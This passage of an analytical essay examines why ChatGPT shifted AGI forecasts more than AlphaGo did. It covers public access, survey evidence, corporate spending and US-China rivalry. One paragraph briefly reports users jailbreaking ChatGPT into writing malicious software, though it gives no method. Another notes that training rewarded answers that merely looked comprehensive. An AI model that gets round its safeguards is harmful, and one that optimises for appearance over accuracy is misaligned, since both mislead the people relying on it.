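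LeCun's remark that ChatGPT was not particularly innovative fits this account fairly well. Popular Science thought he had a point that other companies had similar models, but asked where their tools were. Without access to a model, people outside the laboratories had little more than a paper's claims to judge it by.

### The public and the forecasters

Business opinion moved quickly. Bove reported that more than half of the traders in a JPMorgan Chase survey published around the start of February 2023 named AI and machine learning as the technology most likely to disrupt markets over the next three years, up from 25 per cent a year earlier. In *ChatGPT shows that the A.I. revolution has arrived. We’re not ready*, Shontell (2023) wrote that worries prompted by ChatGPT came up in every conversation at that January's World Economic Forum in Davos, though as editor of Fortune she was mostly hearing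 from executives. Neither source shows that anyone had changed their mind about when AGI would arrive.

Specialists seem to have been less impressed. The Decoder reported that ChatGPT, unlike GPT-3, had not won over the professional community, perhaps because it combined existing methods in a new interface. This is one journalist's impression, and it is hard to reconcile with the 13-year shift in the researchers' survey. The journalist may have been describing people who worked on language models, while the survey covered machine learning as a whole. Many researchers may also have changed their forecasts only after GPT-4.

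Some forecasters may have reacted to GPT-3 itself. The Metaculus date for weakly general AI was fairly early two months after the API opened and had moved much later by October 2021, which would fit early excitement that wore off, but a single reading isn't enough to establish the cause. The stronger evidence is that the date moved sharply earlier in April 2022, after results from models such as PaLM and Chinchilla, which the public could not use at the time. People who followed AI closely were evidently willing to change a forecast substantially because of published results.

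This limits what direct access can explain. Machine-learning researchers could have read the same results, and many could have signed up for the API, yet their forecasts had hardly moved by the summer of 2022. If many were busy with other work, ChatGPT cut the effort of trying a language model to a minute or two, and its fame gave them a reason to try it. Access and publicity would then both have influenced the researchers, and the surveys can't separate the two effects because they did not compare forecasts by how much each respondent had used a chatbot.

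### Studies of use and belief

The best test would have been to find people who had never used a chatbot, give a random half of them access, and later ask everyone what AI could do and when they expected AGI. Comparing users with non-users would give much weaker evidence, because people who already think AI is powerful are more likely to try it. The rise in the JPMorgan survey is even weaker evidence about the effect of using a chatbot, because a great deal besides ChatGPT happened between the two survey years.

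Nobody seems to have run such an experiment in the winter of 2022–23, and it would be difficult now because many people are well past their first encounter with a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) followed 981 people in a four-week randomised study, and about 47 per cent of them already used ChatGPT in text form at least a few times a week. Participants spent an average of 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot during the study. The experiment concerned psychological and social effects, so it doesn't show whether using the chatbot changed anyone's view of AI's abilities.

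An experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) has a more relevant design. The researchers told participants that either an AI or a random generator would predict a choice they were about to make, and randomly decided whether they could interact with it first. In the AI group, those who could interact had eight exchanges with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which asked how they made decisions. After choosing, participants rated the predictor's accuracy from 0 ("always wrong") to 100 ("always correct").

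Comparing the two AI groups directly tests whether talking to a chatbot changes belief in its powers. The test is imperfect because the people who had talked to the chatbot still saw its interface while they chose, and the others did not. The belief is also very specific, since someone might come to think that a chatbot can guess her next choice without thinking that machines will soon be able to do her job.

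The experiments therefore don't test the main claim, that trying ChatGPT made people expect AGI sooner. The claim remains plausible, but the support for it comes from the timing of the forecasts and the contrast with GPT-3.

### Fluency and errors

A sceptic could accept that direct access changed minds but argue that it misled people. We judge other people's intelligence partly by how well they talk, and a chatbot can talk well about things it gets wrong. OpenAI warned at launch that ChatGPT sometimes wrote "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". It also said the model was wordy because the people who rated answers during training preferred longer ones that looked more comprehensive. Training had therefore, to some extent, rewarded answers for looking good.

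An experiment supports part of this objection. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu and Jobanputra, 2025) reports a preregistered online experiment with 304 people that varied how detailed and confident AI answers were. Beliefs changed most after detailed answers given with medium confidence. The effect also depended on whether people were checking facts or evaluating opinions, and on how strongly they already held their view. Presentation can thus affect how far people believe an answer. But the experiment measured beliefs about the subject of the answer, so concluding that polished answers also make people overrate AI in general takes a further step.

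Users also found the errors themselves. Many set out to break ChatGPT, and some got it to write malicious software or discovered *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model do what its developers trained it to refuse. OpenAI encouraged the search by offering up to 500 dollars in API credits for useful feedback. Its staff told Heaven that they had known about most of these problems before the release, so the discoveries mainly informed people outside the company. AlphaGo's audience had no comparable way to look for weaknesses, and only Lee exposed one in public that week, in the fourth game.

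The complaints and discoveries came from more than a few enthusiasts. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, covers posts by 89,346 people. The median user posted once, and about half of each day's posts came from people who had not posted there before. But people who post there are more interested in ChatGPT than most, and many of their posts were presumably not about errors.

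People notice a chatbot's errors mainly in subjects they know, so finding errors only partly protects them from overrating it. A historian who catches an invented battle may still accept an invented drug interaction. People could also underrate ChatGPT if they gave up after one try. OpenAI noted that the model might claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question.

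ChatGPT's fluency probably inflated the public's first reactions more than it inflated researchers' later forecasts. When AI Impacts surveyed researchers in October 2023, they had had more than ten months to see ChatGPT fail, and most knew enough about machine learning not to mistake good prose for understanding. Some may still have been too impressed, but they had also seen GPT-4 avoid many of its predecessor's mistakes.

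## Commercial stakes and national rivalry

AlphaGo brought Google publicity but no product to sell. ChatGPT threatened Google's main business within weeks of its release, and by 2026 the largest technology companies planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, much of it on AI. That spending probably affected AGI forecasts by paying for better models. The dates are weaker evidence that the spending itself persuaded forecasters. National rivalry seems to have changed beliefs about which country leads in AI much more than beliefs about when AGI will arrive.

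### What Google gained from AlphaGo

Google offered a prize of 1 million dollars for the Seoul match, and its own program, AlphaGo, won it. The prize was small compared with DeepMind's costs. According to Quartz's *This is how much Google is spending on cutting edge AI research*, DeepMind lost 123.5 million pounds (about 162 million dollars) in 2016. Its revenue of 40.2 million pounds all came from work for other parts of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Staff and related costs alone were 104.7 million pounds.

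DeepMind's administrative spending, which covers most of what it does, rose from 54 million pounds in 2015 to 164 million in 2016, according to City A.M.'s *Google’s DeepMind tripled its multimillion pound spending on artificial intelligence tech talent*. DeepMind's accounts for 2017 show 334 million. The directors attributed the increase only to the cost of staff and technical infrastructure, though AlphaGo may have helped DeepMind's leaders justify it. Alphabet could easily afford the spending, as it earned 19 billion dollars in 2016, more than a hundred times DeepMind's loss.

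Google had more to gain commercially from the match against Ke Jie in Wuzhen. It had been out of the Chinese search market for seven years and wanted to return. A Reuters report in Fortune, *Google AI Just Beat a Chinese Master* (2017), describes the match as a major bridge-building exercise. Google had released its Translate app in China that March and announced plans to bring back its app store. Alphabet's chairman, Eric Schmidt, opened the summit with a group of mid-level Chinese officials, according to the NZ Herald. The day after the first game, Google held a forum where its researchers spoke alongside people from Chinese companies and universities (Google, 2017).

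Google's most immediate goal was to hire engineers. It had more than 500 staff in Beijing and Shanghai and wanted more, according to Fox Business' *Google Goes to China, Making Play for Talent and Attention*, a Dow Jones report from the week of the match. It also hoped to sell cloud computing, since customers such as Snap had told investors that they could hardly operate in China while Google's servers were restricted there.

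The summit does not seem to have helped Google regain much of the Chinese market. Officials blocked live coverage, so Google lost most of the Chinese audience it had come for. A former Google China executive told Dow Jones that even with official approval, Google would have to win users back from the Chinese companies that had replaced it. One project manager who attended was impressed but said he was unlikely to switch back.

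Google had more success with Chinese developers. Data Center Knowledge reports that a large Chinese food-delivery company built much of its software on TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning tools, but had to modify the tools because China's firewall blocked Google's servers. Google later announced an AI research centre in China.

### The reaction to ChatGPT

Google had reason to fear ChatGPT because people could ask it questions they would otherwise have typed into a search engine. In December 2022 the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had moved teams onto new AI products, according to 9to5Google's *Google at ‘code red’ over ChatGPT*. A month later the newspaper reported that Google had called in its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Its account, carried by Deccan Herald, cited a company presentation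 with plans for more than 20 new products in 2023 and a version of search with chatbot features.

In that account, Pichai declared the code red himself. He later said he was not the one who used the phrase, though Fortune (2023) notes that he did not deny there had been a code red. The threat to search was real enough that Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which put a Google contract worth 3 billion dollars a year at risk.

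Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023. Reuters then found that an advertisement for it misstated which telescope had taken the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. On 8 February Alphabet's shares fell by as much as 9 per cent and closed down 7.68 per cent, which took 100 billion dollars off its market value (The National, 2023). Besides the error, TechCentral mentions a disappointing company event that day and worries that Google was losing ground to Microsoft, though people often blame the whole fall on the error. The shares had risen 15 per cent since the start of the year, so after the fall they were still up about 6 per cent.

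The fall in Alphabet's value is weak evidence of what investors expected about AGI, because they were judging the company's position against a competitor. If they had decided that AGI was close, it isn't obvious that Alphabet, which owns DeepMind, should have lost value. The competitive positions also didn't last. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent his own "code red" memo in December 2025 because Google's Gemini was gaining on ChatGPT.

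Microsoft announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI on 23 January 2023. The announcement (Microsoft, 2023) gave no total, as DW's *Microsoft makes major investment in ChatGPT-creator OpenAI* (2023) noted. The commonly cited figure of $10 billion came up repeatedly in a 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Quartz (2026) lists Microsoft's investments as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

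Microsoft was planning its 2023 investment in OpenAI before ChatGPT came out. GeekWire reports that in April 2022, when the company was preparing to invest the additional $10 billion, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote in an internal email that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. Microsoft had supplied the software for IBM's personal computers and then outgrown it. ChatGPT, released seven months after the email, may have affected the final terms of the investment or how quickly Microsoft put OpenAI's models into its products.

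### Revenue and spending in 2026

OpenAI is a private company, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from people who have seen its investor presentations. Anthropic's figures are more reliable because in October 2026 it filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before selling shares to the public. An S-1 includes audited accounts for full years, but figures for part of a year are usually unaudited.

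| Company | Figure | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Revenue of about $10 billion | July–September 2026 | Leaked, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Operating loss of $10.9 billion | July–September 2026 | Leaked, unaudited |
| OpenAI | Annualised revenue of about $50 billion | End of November 2026 | Secondary report, unaudited |
| Anthropic | Revenue of $4.6 billion | 2025 | Filed, full-year accounts |
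| Anthropic | Revenue of $16.3 billion | January–June 2026 | Filed, probably unaudited |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | Capital spending of about $725 billion | 2026 | Plans |

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to US$10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, a Bloomberg report with one unnamed source. Its losses are also mounting, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Annualised revenue is easy to overstate because it projects a company's current rate of sales over twelve months. OpenAI's figure came down from about 70 billion dollars to 50 billion, partly because of different accounting, according to Blake's *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (2026). By the end of November it had not grown for two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized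 Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

Anthropic's revenue had been only 41 million dollars in 2023, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, also gives a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the first half of 2026. Most of that loss was a non-cash charge caused by the rise in the company's value, and its operating loss was 693 million dollars. OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so their rows are not strictly comparable.

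The capital spending figure comes from a 2026 Tom's Hardware report, which put the four companies' plans 77 per cent above the 410 billion dollars they had spent the year before. Not all of the planned spending is for AI, but OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about 27 billion dollars in the third quarter, or 108 billion at a yearly rate, which is roughly a seventh of the planned total. They are not the only customers, and data centres last for years, but the four companies are clearly counting on much larger sales. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* describes a worldwide fall in AI and technology shares in October 2026, as some investors questioned whether the spending would pay off soon enough.

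### How money could change a forecast

Investment could change expectations about AI timelines in three ways. Forecasters could treat it as evidence, because investors risk their own money on a judgement about AI. It could speed up progress by buying computing power. It could also bias forecasts, because companies with something to sell gain from talk of AGI. If spending changed forecasts, it should have come before the change, and forecasters should have known about it or about what it paid for.

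| When | Money | AGI forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | Microsoft invests $3 billion in OpenAI | Researchers' 50% year for HLMI stays near 2060 |
| April 2022 | Microsoft privately prepares to invest $10 billion more | Metaculus date for weakly general AI moves about ten years earlier |
| January 2023 | Microsoft announces the investment | Metaculus has already made most of its shift |
| October 2023 | Companies are rushing to build chatbots | Researchers' 50% year has moved to 2047 |
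| 2024–2026 | Capital spending reaches hundreds of billions a year | Researchers' year moves to 2042; Metaculus date for general AI stays between 2031 and 2033 |

Microsoft's investment in OpenAI may be evidence of AI's promise, because Microsoft presumably knew more about OpenAI's work than outsiders did and could lose a great deal if it was wrong. But the investment does not show that Microsoft thought success was likely, since a large enough return can justify a bet on something unlikely. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that in early 2023 Microsoft was targeting a return of $92 billion on about $13 billion invested. Nadella testified that the return could just as easily have been zero. If those were the only two outcomes, and we ignore the years of waiting, Microsoft would break even on average with a 14 per cent chance of success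 (13/92).

A useful product could also succeed commercially without being AGI. Microsoft's revenue from its OpenAI business passed $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, according to a report cited by GeekWire. That figure included server rentals and sales of Microsoft's own AI assistant. A Microsoft executive testified to about $9.5 billion, presumably using a narrower definition.

Some of the later investments are weaker evidence still, because the investor is also the supplier. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, Amazon has put at least $13 billion into Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services. Amazon can expect to get much of its money back as sales. Valuations also change too quickly to be a good guide to the distant future. In October 2026, some investors cut their estimate of Anthropic's worth from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion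 within a week, after seeing some of its financial details.

The dates also fit poorly. Metaculus users could not have been reacting to an investment that Microsoft was still discussing in private. Researchers heard about it between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, so it may have influenced some of them, but Microsoft's earlier investments had not changed their forecasts.

Money is a more plausible cause. OpenAI (2023) wrote that it trained all its models on supercomputers it had built with Microsoft. Microsoft's investments in 2019 and 2021 therefore helped pay for the models that later surprised people. The 10 billion dollars from the 2023 deal came too late, because GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022. Not all of this spending increased the total amount of AI research. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it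 had to take scarce computing away from its own AI teams.

The spending after 2023 may have helped bring researchers' forecasts forward again by December 2024. But a forecaster who already expects spending to grow has no reason to choose an earlier date when it does. This could be why the Metaculus date for general AI barely moved during one of the largest investment booms in history. Alternatively, the extra computing power may have brought less progress than its buyers hoped, or forecasters may have been too optimistic in 2023 and the spending only kept their dates from moving later.

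Bias is the hardest of these effects to test. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a long review of the company's filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or having AI improve AI, and that the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. A company selling shares on that basis gains if investors believe the plan can work. However, Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down the dangers and tried to sound as much like a normal company as it could. Sellers benefit when AI seems both powerful and manageable, which isn't quite the same as benefiting from predictions that AGI will arrive soon.

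AI companies had been making ambitious claims for years before ChatGPT. Hassabis once described DeepMind's aim as "solving intelligence, and then using that to solve everything else", and Google reportedly paid 400 million pounds for the company in 2014. If such claims strongly affected researchers, their forecasts should have moved before 2022. The claims may have become more persuasive once people could try ChatGPT. Researchers outside the companies also benefit from a boom, through grants and job offers, and the surveys did not test whether that affected their answers.

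### Rivalry in 2016 and 2023

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, the defence analyst Gregory Allen argued that Sputnik showed Americans that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it. He thought China had learned both lessons about AI from AlphaGo. Americans could learn at most the first, because the program belonged to an American company and Go meant little to most of them.

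The American response in 2016 was modest. The White House's three reports on AI led to no large programme. In 2017, Allen complained that the Trump administration's latest budget would cut the National Science Foundation's AI funding by 10 per cent. He was writing partly in response to Schmidt's warning that autumn that China would soon challenge the American lead. Schmidt had been courting Chinese officials in Wuzhen in May. A technology executive could gain from both better relations with China and more American research money, though that does not make his warning wrong.

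Kai-Fu Lee popularised the Sputnik comparison in *AI Superpowers*, and his views in that book are the clearest sign that this rivalry had little to do with AGI. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, he put AGI decades or centuries away, if it was possible at all. He expected the gains from AI to go to whoever applied it best.

The US government reacted much more strongly to ChatGPT than it had to AlphaGo in 2016, even though ChatGPT was American and so, on Allen's account, should not have alarmed it. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Two days later Britain opened a summit at Bletchley Park, where the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration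 on the risks of the most advanced AI.

Governments evidently can respond strongly without a foreign rival. The two governments were mostly worried about what AI might do, including helping people build weapons or attack computer systems. This worry is closer to a belief about timing than anything in the plans that followed AlphaGo, since preparing for dangerous systems that are fifty years away has little point. But a model could help someone attack a computer network without being anywhere near AGI, and neither the order nor the declaration gave a date for AGI. GPT-4 and the open letters of 2023 probably contributed to the response too.

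Washington's emphasis on risk did not last. In his first week back in office, in January 2025, President Trump dropped Biden's order and announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre project with OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *China’s AI Sputnik moment is not what it seems*.

### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, in the same week. R1 resembled ChatGPT in most of the ways that might explain ChatGPT's effect. It could handle many kinds of task, anyone could use it for free, and its release cost other companies' shareholders money. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17 per cent of its value in a day, and American technology shares lost about 1 trillion dollars, ten times the fall in Alphabet's value after the Bard advertisement. In a post on 26 January, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik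 moment" (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*).

Beliefs about standing clearly changed. Hetzner wrote that China seemed to have caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. Investors had assumed that only a few American companies could afford to build such models, and DeepSeek claimed a training cost of just 5.6 million dollars. (The figure was for the final training run of the model underneath R1 and left out earlier experiments.)

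There is no sign that AGI forecasts moved earlier. The Metaculus dates for general and weakly general AI were both later in June 2025 than in December 2024, the month before R1's release. A brief reaction could have come and gone in those six months, or something else might have pushed the dates later and hidden R1's effect. AI Impacts had finished its latest survey of researchers in December 2024, too early to capture any reaction. But if R1 had affected forecasts as the results of April 2022 did, the change should still have been visible in June.

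A large shift in forecasts would have been hard to justify. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model four months before R1, so people already knew such systems were possible. R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several standard tests at about one twenty-seventh of the price, according to Engelsberg Ideas, but reportedly did worse in private tests of practical tasks. The main news was who had built it and how cheaply. Lower costs could still bring AGI closer, since American laboratories could use the same methods and put the computing power they saved into stronger models. Forecasters either gave this possibility little weight or had already expected costs to fall.

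The American race for AGI was under way before R1. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. Stargate was also announced before the market panic.

Some people think Americans should not have been surprised by DeepSeek. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise*, by a writer who worked at Baidu from about 2013 to 2016, cites years of state planning, China's large supply of engineers and its rapid growth in AI patents and research. It also notes that DeepSeek's previous model, V3, was already beating well-known American models on common tests in 2024. An article in *American Affairs* also says observers had ignored the available evidence, but it describes DeepSeek's technical advances as overstated.

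This view is persuasive about China's general ability to build good models, and the evidence from V3 was public before the panic began. The writer's claim that such rapid progress was "all but inevitable" is less convincing, because that is easier to say in hindsight. According to Engelsberg Ideas, many observers in 2018 thought China was winning, but a few years later most thought it was behind and unlikely to catch up, so anyone who relied on expert opinion would have been surprised at least once.
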